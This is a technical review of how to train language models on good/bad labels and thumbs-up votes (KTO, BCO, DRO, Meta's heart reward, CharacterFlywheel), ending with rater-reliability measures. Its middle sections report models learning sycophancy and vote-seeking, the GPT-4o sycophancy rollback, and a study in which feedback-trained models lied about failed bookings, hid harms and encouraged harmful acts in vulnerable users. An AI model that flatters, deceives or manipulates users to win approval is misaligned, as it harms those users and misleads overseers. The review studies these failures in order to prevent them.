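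KTO pushes a response up when $\lambda_D\, p$ is greater than $\lambda_U (1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of raters who call the response good and $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ are the weights on good and bad examples. If good examples count ten times as much as bad ones, $p$ only has to exceed about 9%. In a dataset with one good label for every ten bad ones, 9% is also the average. Correcting for unbalanced data therefore changes what KTO rewards, from responses that most raters like to responses that do better than average. That is sensible for general helpfulness but worrying for safety, where KTO could still push up a response that 85% of raters call bad.

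Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend KTO when outputs are already labeled good or bad, especially if one label is rare. For comparison data, they expect DPO to do better when the labels are clean and consistent, because KTO may ignore difficult examples that it should learn, but they expect KTO to do better when the labels come from many people with conflicting tastes. They also note that resolving such conflicts in the majority's favor is hard to reconcile with many theories of fairness.

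### Later comparisons with DPO

Independent tests have not reproduced the large gap on GSM8K. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 models on pairs built from their own answers to GSM8K problems, changing only the loss. At 1.5 billion parameters, KTO averaged 50.5 and DPO 49.8 over five runs each. The runs varied by about two points either way, so the test could easily miss a real difference of up to about four points but would almost certainly have detected one of 13.5 points.

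At 7 billion parameters, DPO led 83.9 to 80.2, from a starting score of 75.8. Li tested 19 alternatives to DPO, and none was significantly better. On general reasoning tests outside the training data, the trained 1.5-billion-parameter models all scored within half a point of each other.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on preferences about summaries of Reddit posts, then had it summarise news articles. An AI judge compared the results with human summaries. When the earlier imitation stage used only Reddit data, KTO won 51.1% of the time and DPO 38.3%. When it used both Reddit and news data, DPO won 68.5% and KTO 55.4%. Which method did better depended on the data in the imitation stage, so neither has a dependable advantage here.

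A larger benchmark is less favourable to KTO. In *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025) tested seventeen methods in more than 3,500 training runs on models of 2 billion parameters. The five methods they name as consistently best include DPO but not KTO. But their version of DPO collected new preferences during training, which is a considerable advantage over learning from a fixed dataset and isn't possible for a developer who has only a log of good and bad marks.

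Learning rates complicate these comparisons. Li used $10^{-6}$ for every method. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026), a study of what models learn from preference pairs, used $5 \times 10^{-8}$ for both DPO and KTO, a hundredth of the rate recommended for KTO. Low rates may hold KTO back, but they can't be the whole explanation, because Ethayarajh and colleagues ran most of their 2024 experiments at DPO's default rate and KTO still performed better.

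KTO and DPO seem to perform roughly equally well on labels made from comparisons, and which one does better depends on the model, the task and the tuning. This is encouraging for someone who has only good and bad labels. But none of these tests used real unpaired labels, so they can't show how much worse those are.

### Training a classifier instead

There is a more obvious way to use good and bad labels, which is to train an ordinary classifier. Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, do this with the language model itself, using DPO's implied reward $h_\theta$ as the classifier's log-odds that a response is good. They call the method BCO. It rests on an inequality that holds for any constant $\delta$:

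$$-\log\sigma(h_w - h_l) \;<\; -\log\sigma(h_w - \delta) \;-\; \log\sigma(\delta - h_l)$$

The left side is the DPO loss for a pair with implied rewards $h_w$ and $h_l$. The right side is the classifier's loss on the same two responses. It has separate terms for the good and bad responses, so a developer can compute it without pairs. When the classifier's loss is small, the DPO loss is even smaller.

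The constant $\delta$ serves the same purpose as KTO's reference point. Suppose the good response has an implied reward of 5 and the bad one 3. The DPO loss is 0.13. The classifier's loss is 3.06 with $\delta = 0$, almost all of it because the bad response has a positive reward. With $\delta = 4$, halfway between the two rewards, the classifier's loss falls to 0.63. BCO sets $\delta$ to the midpoint between the average reward of the good examples and the average reward of the bad ones.

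BCO also corrects for the tendency of good and bad labels to come from different prompts. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of good and bad labels, but 80% of the labels on writing prompts are good and only 20% of those on coding prompts are. BCO multiplies the weight of each bad example by the odds that a label on that kind of prompt is good, which a small classifier estimates from the prompt's text. A bad writing example then counts 4 times as much and a bad coding example a quarter as much, which balances good and bad within each topic. The drawback is that coding, where the model most needs to improve, gets only a fifth of the total weight.

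Jung and colleagues compared the methods on models of 1.6 and 7 billion parameters. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, split into single responses, KTO improved the models about half as much as DPO did, while the classifier with the shift $\delta$ did about as well as DPO. In a harder test, most good examples came from chat prompts and most bad ones from a set of standard language tasks. When only a quarter of the data came from prompts with both labels, KTO made the model worse at the language tasks, while BCO still improved it.

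They also imitated real feedback by labeling a response good if its helpfulness score in UltraFeedback was 5 and bad otherwise. KTO failed to improve the smaller model on two of three such datasets, while BCO improved both models on all three. This is the best evidence that mismatched prompts can harm KTO, but it comes from the team that designed BCO, and they trained KTO at a fifth of the learning rate that KTO's designers suggest.

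The two teams also disagree about the shape of the loss. When Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced KTO's curve with a classifier's log loss and kept the reference point, the GSM8K score fell from 53.5 to 42.5. The disagreement may arise because their reference point was the estimated drift, while BCO uses a midpoint. Each team may also have tuned its own method better.

A developer can instead train a separate reward model as the classifier, and then run reinforcement learning. This adds a stage but handles mismatched prompts more naturally. If coding responses mostly get bad labels, the reward model can lower all their scores equally, which leaves the best policy unchanged. A language model trained directly can't do this, because its probabilities for each prompt must add up to one. If it lowers the probability of all the labelled responses, it has to raise the probability of unlabelled ones.

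Direct Reward Optimization (DRO), another of the methods in Spangher and colleagues' benchmark, gets a similar benefit without reinforcement learning. It takes one response with a numerical reward $s$, which could be 1 for good and 0 for bad, and minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(s - V(x) - h_\theta(x,y)\big)^2\Big]$$

Here $V(x)$ is a learned baseline for the prompt, which stands in for the term $\beta \ln Z(x)$ that cancels out when DPO compares two responses. On an easy prompt with a baseline of 0.8, the target implied reward is only 0.2 for a good response and −0.8 for a bad one. On a hard prompt with a baseline of 0.1, the targets are 0.9 and −0.1, so a rare success affects the model more than another failure does. In the benchmark, DRO's reward rose during training much as the best methods' rewards did, but DRO was not listed among the top performers.

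Learning from good and bad labels does not require KTO's particular curve, at least on small models. Ethayarajh and colleagues tested a cruder method that gave every good response a reward of +1 and every bad one −1, and trained on these rewards with a simplified version of PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. It matched DPO on every model except the largest, which had 30 billion parameters, but it was unstable and sensitive to its settings.

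### Recent uses in code and diffusion models

Code suits these methods because a test can supply the label. If a program fails, a single bad label would lower the probability of all its code, including the parts that work. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (Nechnech, Kim and colleagues, 2026) therefore labels each function as well as the whole program. Its method, Step-KTOder, splits a program into functions, tests each one separately, and adds a KTO loss for every function to the loss for the whole program.

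The faults were mostly in the functions labeled bad. When the researchers replaced those functions in failing programs with correct versions, 74.9% of the programs passed. Replacing the same number of functions at random repaired 32.9%, and replacing functions labeled good repaired 1.2%.

The improvement from training on these labels is much smaller. On BigCodeBench Hard, a set of 148 difficult programming problems, Step-KTOder solved one or two more problems than ordinary KTO on each of three models. The 11.5% gain the paper reports for the smallest model is a difference of one problem, 10 instead of 9. Step-KTOder stayed ahead of KTO in three repeated runs. Ordinary KTO and DPO were within one problem of each other on all three models.

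Researchers have also applied KTO to diffusion language models, which start from a masked text and refine all of it in parallel instead of writing from left to right. Calculating the exact probability these models give a response takes too much computation, so Jindal, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization*, estimate a lower bound from random samples. For the reference point, they replace the mismatched pairs with the average implied reward of the batch, which needs no extra computation.

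An AI judge preferred the trained version of an 8-billion-parameter model to the original 65.9% of the time on one dataset and 62.3% on another. The model gained more from additional good examples than from additional bad ones, which fits the advice to give good examples slightly more weight. Jindal and colleagues point out that each example takes half the computation of a pairwise example. That saves memory, but a pairwise example contains two responses, so the computation per response is about the same.

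### What a good/bad label leaves out

A good or bad label doesn't record how good or bad a response is. In the simulated feedback that Jung and colleagues used, responses with scores of 1 and 4 both became bad examples, and training pushed the model away from both. A developer who already has ratings can keep some of this information. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest setting a threshold on the rating scale and giving more weight to responses further from it.

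A developer also learns most from good/bad labels on responses near the rater's threshold, and very little from labels on the rest. Suppose a rater perceives quality with logistic noise, and two responses are 3 and 5 units above the rater's threshold. The rater would call the first good 95% of the time and the second 99% of the time. The developer would need about 125 labels on each response for the difference between these rates to reach two standard errors. In a plain comparison with the same amount of noise, the rater would pick the better response 88% of the time. Good/bad labels therefore become much less useful as a model improves and most of its responses become acceptable, unless the developer also raises the standard for "good".

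Raters also set different thresholds for calling a response good, just as they use rating scales differently. If a response is 2 units above a lenient rater's threshold and 2 units below a strict rater's, the lenient rater would call it good 88% of the time and the strict rater only 12%.

AI judges have the same problem. Nechnech and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 mini to label functions in place of the tests. It agreed with the tests on 94.1% of the functions that failed but on only 52.2% of those that passed. Training on its labels gave worse results than training on the test results, because the judge had labeled almost half of the correct functions as bad. The overall agreement of 73.2% does not show this imbalance, so anyone using an AI judge should check its errors on good and bad responses separately.

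If the developer knows who gave each label, a separate reward model can correct for each rater's strictness with the severity term that the Rasch model uses for ratings. KTO has no such term, so a developer who uses it should at least have every rater label responses on all the topics.

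## Using thumbs-up and thumbs-down from live users

A developer can collect good/bad labels without paying anyone for them by putting thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under a chatbot's responses. The labels also come from the people the developer wants to please, who know what they were asking for better than a contractor reading the conversation later.

Unlike paid raters, who label every response the developer sends them, users vote only when they feel like it. Most never do, and those who do are often unusually pleased or annoyed. They also tend to vote soon after reading a response, before they know whether its advice worked. So votes can be a misleading measure of how good a model is, and training on them can teach it to please people in ways that don't help them.

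### What share of the responses was good?

Suppose users give a thumbs-up to 5% of responses and a thumbs-down to 10%. A third of the votes are positive, but it doesn't follow that a third of the responses were good. Let $q$ be the share of all responses that satisfied the user, and let $r_+$ and $r_-$ be the chances that a satisfied and a dissatisfied user vote. If people vote honestly, the shares of responses with a thumbs-up ($u$) and a thumbs-down ($v$) are

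$$u = q\,r_+, \qquad v = (1-q)\,r_-$$

Writing $\kappa = r_-/r_+$ for how much more readily dissatisfied users vote, the share of good responses is

$$q = \frac{\kappa u}{\kappa u + v}$$

The same 5% and 10% fit very different products:

| $\kappa$ | Satisfied users who vote | Dissatisfied users who vote | Share of responses that were good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% | 12.5% | 20% |
| 1 | 15% | 15% | 33% |
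| 2 | 10% | 20% | 50% |
| 4 | 7.5% | 30% | 67% |
| 10 | 6% | 60% | 83% |

Without knowing $\kappa$, the developer can conclude only that at least 5% of the responses were good and at least 10% were bad. With more votes, the developer could measure the 5% and the 10% more precisely, but couldn't narrow the possible range for the share of good responses. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) describes the problem as having two equations and three unknowns.

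The gap can be large in practice. Morandi and Viswanathan cite a deployed system in which 34% of votes were positive but the estimated quality after correction was 83%. Under the formula above, dissatisfied users would have to be about 9.5 times as likely to vote as satisfied ones to produce that gap.

Their own method sorts conversations into topics and weights each topic by its share of all traffic instead of its share of votes. This helps if, say, coding questions attract more votes than recipes, but not if unhappy users vote more readily within every topic, so the method also needs rough guesses for $r_+$ and $\kappa$. The default guesses are that about 7% of satisfied users vote and that $\kappa$ is about 2.5, with a wide margin around each.

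The method was tested on 10,232 responses from UltraFeedback, with a GPT-4 score of 7 or more counted as good. Simulated users voted honestly but were up to ten times as likely to vote when dissatisfied. The true share of good responses was 62%. Counting votes gave an estimate of 26%, weighting by topic alone gave 36%, and the full method gave 55%, with a 95% interval from 38% to 72%. In 50 repetitions with new voting habits, the interval always contained the true value.

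That is a big improvement over counting votes, but the guesses matched the simulation well, where satisfied users voted 7% of the time on average. When the simulated users were equally likely to vote whether satisfied or not, the correction raised the error from the plain count's 2.5 points to 12.5.

Morandi and Viswanathan suggest that developers set the guess for $\kappa$ from their dashboard, by dividing the thumbs-down rate by the thumbs-up rate. If 10% of responses get a thumbs-down and 5% get a thumbs-up, this gives 2. But putting $\kappa = v/u$ into the formula gives $q = 50\%$ whatever the two rates are, because the shortcut assumes that half the responses were good. The wide margins allow for some error in that assumption, but they don't let developers distinguish a good product from a mediocre one.

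A simpler method is to have raters judge a random sample of responses, including those without votes. With a sample of 400, the estimated share of good responses has a standard error of at most 2.5 percentage points, and comparing the sample with the votes gives an estimate of $\kappa$. Morandi and Viswanathan recommend such a sample as a check on their method. It could also replace the guess, and the votes could then be used to track changes between samples.

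### When uneven voting changes the reward

A developer who only wants to train on votes can sometimes ignore this problem. A classifier trained to tell thumbs-up from thumbs-down learns the log-odds

$$\ln\frac{q\,r_+}{(1-q)\,r_-} = \ln\frac{q}{1-q} - \ln\kappa$$

where $q$ is now the chance that a particular response satisfies the user. If $\kappa$ is the same for every response to a prompt, $\ln\kappa$ is only a per-prompt constant and doesn't change the best model.

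Votes can misrepresent how good a response is when the response itself affects who votes. Suppose a warm reply and a plain one each satisfy 60% of users. Dissatisfied users vote 4% of the time after both replies. Satisfied users also vote 4% of the time after the warm reply, but only 1% of the time after the plain one. As a result, 60% of the votes on the warm reply are positive, compared with 27% on the plain one. The classifier gives the warm reply a reward 1.4 higher, although the two satisfy users equally often. KTO with equal weights would make the warm reply more likely and the plain one less likely.

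Counting silence as a negative label doesn't solve this, because the classifier then learns the chance of a thumbs-up, $q\,r_+$, which is four times as high for the warm reply. It therefore rewards whatever makes a satisfied person more likely to press the button.

### Training on hearts

Meta tested this kind of training on real users in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The training used the "love" reaction, a heart that people can leave on a message from the Meta AI chatbot by pressing and holding it. About 0.1% of messages get one, so collecting the 100,000 hearts in the training data would take about 100 million messages.

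They chose hearts over thumbs partly because hearts correlated with longer use. When the share of a new user's first-day messages with a heart was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. The same difference in thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. These are correlations, and people who already like chatbots probably leave more hearts and come back more often.

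Han and colleagues then trained an 8-billion-parameter model to predict whether a response would get a heart, counting every other response as a negative example. Across ten versions of the chatbot, each version's average prediction on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts it received from real users. But none of these versions had been trained on the predictions, so the result doesn't show that the predictions stay reliable once a model is trained to raise them.

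To find out, they trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. All three used a weight of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, but each used a different weight for the predicted hearts. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from live users.

| | No weight on hearts | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts per message | – | +9.7% | +28% |
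| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% gain is clear but small in absolute terms, at about 280 more hearts per million messages. The 95% interval for the 9.7% gain runs from 0.7% to 19%, and its calculation assumes that messages are independent, though one user may send many. The percentage fall in helpfulness is hard to interpret because a Bradley-Terry reward has no fixed zero, but the fall was clearly larger for the version that got more hearts.

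Users often leave a heart as they end a pleasant conversation. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely to get one, so the model learned to say goodbye. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, and the version with the higher weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user typing gibberish.

The replies also became more cheerful, and the largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Han and colleagues found that the heart model was poor at telling factual answers from false ones and sometimes marked down correct refusals. They conclude that it mainly captures a positive tone and shouldn't be the only basis for deciding whether to release a model. They suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when the helpfulness score is already high, so that a model can't trade one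 for the other.

### CharacterFlywheel and its four biases

Another Meta team reached a more cautious conclusion in *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), which describes 15 versions of a model that plays characters for users of Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team wanted to increase engagement, and measured how regularly people used the characters (breadth) and how much active users used them (depth).

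Their main reward model learned from annotators' comparisons. They also trained classifiers to predict five things users might do after a response: continue the conversation within ten minutes, leave a heart, give a thumbs-up, give a thumbs-down, or write feedback. They kept only the predictions of continuing and thumbs-up, which were the most consistent.

In a small study, both predictions had a "high correlation" with the main reward model. They gave similar win rates between versions, and their scores rose over several successive versions. That is encouraging, although Nie and colleagues give no coefficient, and two scores can agree about which version is better on average while disagreeing about many individual responses. They nevertheless decided against using the predictions as a reward in reinforcement learning, because they had found four biases:

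- **Delayed votes.** Users often skip the vote when the model asks a clarifying question, then reward the final answer. The thumbs-up model therefore prefers long answers to clarifying questions, even when the question made the good answer possible.
- **Votes at the end.** People tend to give a thumbs-up as a conversation ends, when thanks and good wishes are common, so the model learns to favour flattery.
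- **Different uses.** The ratio of positive to negative votes varies widely between, for example, romantic role-play and image generation. A classifier can predict votes fairly well by recognising the use, without judging the response.
- **Earlier mood.** The classifier relies too much on how satisfied the user already seemed in earlier turns and too little on the latest response.

The biases from delayed votes and from votes at the end do the most direct harm in reinforcement learning, because they change which response to a prompt scores highest. The type of use and the user's earlier mood are mostly the same for every response to a prompt, so their effects mostly cancel when the responses are compared. They still do damage elsewhere, because the classifier may learn little about quality, and a developer who keeps only responses above a fixed score will fill the training set with responses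 from uses where voters are generous.

Nie and colleagues also describe the failure of their twelfth version. The reward model preferred it to its predecessor on 70.7% of prompts from user traffic, well above the usual 50–65%, but on only 43.7% of prompts from internal testing. In a live test, breadth hardly changed (+0.05%) and depth fell by 2.9%. Emoji use had also risen sharply. They blame a reward model that had overfitted to user traffic, and now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning. They don't report that this version trained on predicted thumbs, so its failure is evidence about optimizing any learned reward too far, rather than about votes specifically.

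After this, they used the thumbs-up and continuation scores only to help rank samples. The current models write several responses to a prompt, the scores help pick the best, and the next model learns to imitate it. This limits the damage, because the scores only affect the choice among responses that a model already produces, but it doesn't rule it out. The training on hearts also picked the best of four responses, and the model had still learned to say goodbye after about 10,000 steps. The weight on the votes and the number of rounds matter as much as the method.

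Seven of the eight versions that Meta released to the public raised engagement in live tests, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. But engagement itself measures what users do in the moment, and a companion that people find hard to leave would score well on it.

### GPT-4o in April 2025

The best-known example of the problem is an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, that OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025. The update unintentionally made the model flatter users, endorse their doubts and anger, and encourage impulsive decisions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

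OpenAI first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In a longer account on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it reported that the update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes to the existing ones. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check.

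The votes may have been only one of several causes. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but that the changes may have contributed in combination. It called this an early assessment and published no test of the update without the votes. Still, its view that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers fits what both Meta teams found.

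OpenAI's checks also failed to catch the problem. The new model did well on the standard evaluations, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy. Users in a small live test liked the model, but this was weak evidence because the test relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes that had gone into training. A model that had learned to win votes by flattery would therefore look like an improvement.

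Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the numbers were positive. It later called this the wrong decision. It promised to let behaviour problems block a release even when live tests look good, to add tests for sycophancy, to give more weight to hands-on testing, and to let volunteers try some models early. In its first account, it had also promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. That is a sensible aim, but Han and colleagues warn that long-term outcomes, such as whether a user comes back, are hard to predict from a single response.

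### Can a model learn to manipulate the people who vote?

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on user votes could produce worse behaviour than flattery. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with repeated rounds of KTO. In each round, other language models played the users and rated the latest responses. They labelled the highest-rated interactions thumbs-up and the lowest-rated thumbs-down, and trained on these labels in the next round. The simulated users rewarded bad behaviour in ways that some real people plausibly might.

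| Setting | What won good ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for something harmful the user wants to do, such as taking drugs | To encourage it |
| Booking a trip | No mention that the booking tool had failed | To claim success, or to talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on a risky choice | The user makes the choice and enjoys it | To leave out the harmful consequences |
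| Political questions | Agreement | To agree with even extreme views |

The model had already been safety-trained and at first behaved well in most of the four settings. Within a few rounds, it behaved harmfully in all of them, and this behaviour grew more extreme as training continued. The same happened with Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters.

In another experiment, only 2% of the users in the therapy setting rewarded harmful encouragement. The model still learned to encourage harm, but only when clues in the conversation about the user's character matched this vulnerable group. Votes from the other 98% didn't prevent this, because they came from conversations with different clues. Uneven voting could make the problem worse. If the 2% voted ten times as readily as everyone else, they would cast 17% of the votes.

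This risk is greater with users than with paid raters. A model usually has no information about the rater who will judge its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. But a user's messages reveal a good deal about them, so the model can also learn tricks that work on particular kinds of users.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing in ordinary safety data helped little, even when it made up as much as 75% of the training set. Having GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training worked better, but in the booking setting the model went from lying about bookings to discouraging people from making them, which is harder to notice.

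Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity mostly did not detect the change. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored the same as the original. With added safety data, models scored better on these tests but remained about as harmful in the therapy setting.

These experiments don't measure how often a real product would become manipulative. The researchers picked settings where they expected trouble, and they acknowledge that the setting about risky choices was unrealistic. The experiments do show that a fairly ordinary training method can produce manipulative behaviour when some users reward it and the model can recognise those users. A developer therefore has to check how the model treats particular groups of users, because averages can hide the problem.

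### What users notice that models miss

Developers should still pay attention to their users. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, tested whether feedback helps a model correct its own answers. They took strong answers to 500 difficult questions and had a model insert small errors of four kinds, such as swapping cause and effect or leaving out an essential detail. They then asked two models to improve the damaged answers, with different amounts of simulated feedback. The table shows how often the models removed the error.

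| Feedback | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| The answer is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What is wrong | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

The second row is the closest to a thumbs-down. Even this limited feedback helped, although the larger model's gain of 3.4 points is only about two standard errors. A real thumbs-down is less useful, because every answer in the experiment contained an error, while a real user may give a thumbs-down to a correct answer they dislike.

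The results were similar for 1,000 complaints from real conversations. Gemini resolved the problem 89% of the time with the user's complaint and 70% without it, and Qwen 53% with it and 26% without. These figures are less reliable because the AI judge that decided whether each revision had dealt with the complaint agreed only weakly with human annotators (a kappa of 0.24, compared with 0.81 for the inserted errors).

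Gemini fixed most of the inserted errors unaided, so the title's claim that models can't detect this signal is too strong. But AI judges often overlooked the errors that remained. Don-Yehiya and colleagues picked cases where only the revision made with feedback had solved the problem, and asked Gemini 3.1 Pro which revision was better. When Gemini 3 Flash had written the revisions, the judge chose the right one 54.6% of the time for inserted errors and 34% for real complaints. It seemed to favor improvements in style.

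This limits how far a developer can rely on AI judges to clean up votes. Letting a judge overrule users whenever it disagrees with them would remove some votes that reward flattery, but it would also discard complaints about errors the judge can't detect. Sending these disagreements to a human expert is safer.

The experiments tested revisions and written feedback, not training on thumbs, so they don't show that votes make a good reward. They do support treating a thumbs-down as a sign that a response deserves a closer look. The complaints also need sorting. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a model check whether each complaint should apply to everyone who asks the same question, and only 47.9% passed. The rest were personal preferences, as when a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan.

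### Labels that come with the task

Some products get a label on nearly every response because the user has to do something with it. When a code editor suggests the next few lines, the programmer either accepts them or keeps typing. This largely removes the problem of who chooses to vote. It also lets a developer train the model to stay silent. If an accepted suggestion earns 3 points, a rejected one loses 1 and silence earns nothing, then showing a suggestion with a chance $p$ of acceptance pays off when

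$$3p - (1-p) > 0$$

which means when $p$ is above 25%.

An accepted suggestion can still be wrong. A programmer may accept code that looks right and find the bug a week later, or accept a poor suggestion because editing it is quicker than writing from scratch. The model's developer can partly correct for this by also recording whether the code is still there the next day and whether it passes its tests.

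Chatbots have no equally clear signal. CharacterFlywheel predicts whether the user will continue the conversation after each response. But a user may continue because the answer was interesting, or because it missed the point and they have to ask again.

### Checks before training on votes

A developer can start by sampling a few hundred responses that got a thumbs-up, a few hundred that got a thumbs-down and a few hundred that got no vote. Raters then judge them without seeing the votes. The results, weighted by how common each group is, show how readily satisfied and dissatisfied users vote, and how often a vote contradicts a careful judgment. Comparing short replies with long ones, or warm replies with plain ones, shows whether style changes who votes.

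Another useful check is to train a classifier to predict votes from the prompt and earlier conversation, without the response. If it does nearly as well as one that also uses the response, the votes mostly reflect the topic or the user's mood. In that case, the developer can subtract the classifier's prediction from the reward, or collect votes on several responses to the same prompt.

Developers can test what the vote model rewards by making small edits to a response and comparing the scores. They can add a goodbye, a compliment or a few emojis to see whether the score rises. They can also replace a needed clarifying question with a confident guess to test for the bias from delayed votes, or insert a factual error, as Don-Yehiya and colleagues did, to see whether the score falls.

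If the vote model passes, the developer can train several versions with different weights on the votes, including zero, and compare them on measures that the votes didn't influence. These should include tests for sycophancy and conversations with simulated users who differ only in how vulnerable they seem. People also need to read responses from the conversations that the model trained on, because general benchmarks can miss behaviour that appears only in those conversations. The developer should decide in advance which results would stop the release, so that a rise in thumbs-up doesn't lead it to ignore them.

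## Comparing the cost and reliability of the labels

Votes from users are free, but checking whether they can be trusted is expensive. Developers also have to weigh cost against reliability when they pay raters, because a fixed budget buys either many simple labels or fewer detailed ones, and the better choice depends on how reliable each kind is. They can measure reliability by checking whether different raters agree and whether the same rater gives the same answer twice.

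### Agreement beyond chance

Raters sometimes agree by luck. Suppose two raters each prefer the longer response in 90% of pairs, and their choices are otherwise unrelated. They will still agree on 82% of pairs, since 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. If these two raters agree on 85% of pairs, kappa is only 0.17. If each had chosen the longer response half the time, the same 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70.

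In an extreme case from *PairPref* (2026), one annotator accepted all 200 items in a quality check and the other accepted 199. They agreed on 99.5% of the items, but kappa was 0, because agreement on the common answer doesn't show that they would agree on the exceptions.

Kappa is often modest for difficult comparisons. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, a kappa of 0.41. A model trained on these labels can be more than 71.4% accurate, although the paper treats that figure as a practical upper limit. For example, if 83% of experts preferred one response in each pair, two experts would agree about 72% of the time, but a model that always predicted the majority's choice would match an expert 83% of the time.

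For graded comparisons, weighted kappa counts near misses as partial agreement. It is 1 minus the ratio of the average penalty for disagreement to the average penalty expected by chance. Suppose two raters use four grades equally often, from 1 for "A much better" to 4 for "B much better", and the penalty is the squared distance between their answers. The average penalty expected by chance is then 2.5. If the raters agree exactly on 60 of 100 pairs and are one step apart on the other 40, the average penalty is 0.4 and weighted kappa is 0.84. If they are three steps apart on those 40, weighted kappa is −0.44. Ordinary kappa is 0.47 in both cases because it treats all disagreements alike.

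Weighted kappa can be high even when raters often disagree about which response is better. "A slightly better" and "B slightly better" are also one step apart, so weighted kappa would still be 0.84 if all 40 disagreements were between these two labels. But the raters would have picked opposite winners in 40% of pairs, and kappa for the winner alone would be 0.2. Developers should therefore calculate agreement on the winner separately.

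Ties can make agreement look worse than it is. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five annotators judged 120 pairs of answers with only moderate agreement (an alpha of 0.47). In 63% of their disagreements, one annotator called a tie and the other picked a winner. When both picked a winner, kappa averaged 0.68.

Averages over many raters can be very stable even when individual labels are not. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which studied advertising in chatbot answers, repeatedly split its annotations into random halves and found a reliability of about 0.97 between the two halves' overall preferences. Such averages can show which kind of advertising people prefer, but they don't make the label on a single pair reliable.

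### Asking the same rater again

When raters disagree, they may have different tastes, or each may be answering inconsistently. Repeating a question to the same person helps tell these apart. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) did this in a study of chatbots that remember their users. Its final dataset came from 87 participants, who compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. Only one answer in each pair drew on stored memories about the participant. The five options ran from "A much better" to "B much better", with "about the same" in the middle.

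Three days later, ten participants repeated a total of 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices.

| First answer | Preferred the same response again | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| Both grades | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

Some of the inconsistent answers may have been changes to "about the same" rather than reversals, since both counted as failures to repeat the preference. Ties made up 18% of the main dataset. Someone who answered at random with that share of ties would choose the same response again about 41% of the time, so even the 58.6% is better than guessing.

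One would expect this difference between the two grades if "much better" marks a more stable preference. But the 15-point gap has a standard error of about 11 points, and the real uncertainty is larger because all the answers came from ten people. The pairs also weren't typical, because the researchers selected pairs in which memory made a substantial difference.

The researchers still dropped every "slightly better" label from their reward-model experiments, which left 291 of the 673 comparisons with a winner. That is a lot of data to discard based on 29 repeated judgments. Giving the weaker labels less weight would have kept some of their information.

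### Answers without a preference behind them

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that some labels reflect no stable preference. They draw on decades of survey research in which people gave opinions on questions they had no view about. They call such answers non-attitudes and would exclude them or give them less weight. Other answers are preferences people form on the spot from whatever they happen to notice, so these may change with the wording. A third group comes from a confusing form or careless reading, and the rest are genuine preferences.

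The evidence comes from two datasets with scores from 0 to 100. In PRISM people scored chatbot responses, and in PluriHarms they scored how harmful prompts are. When the same person scored two very similar items, the scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of cases in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms. One person scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another scored instructions for sabotaging a reactor's safety systems 100 in one wording and 0 in another.

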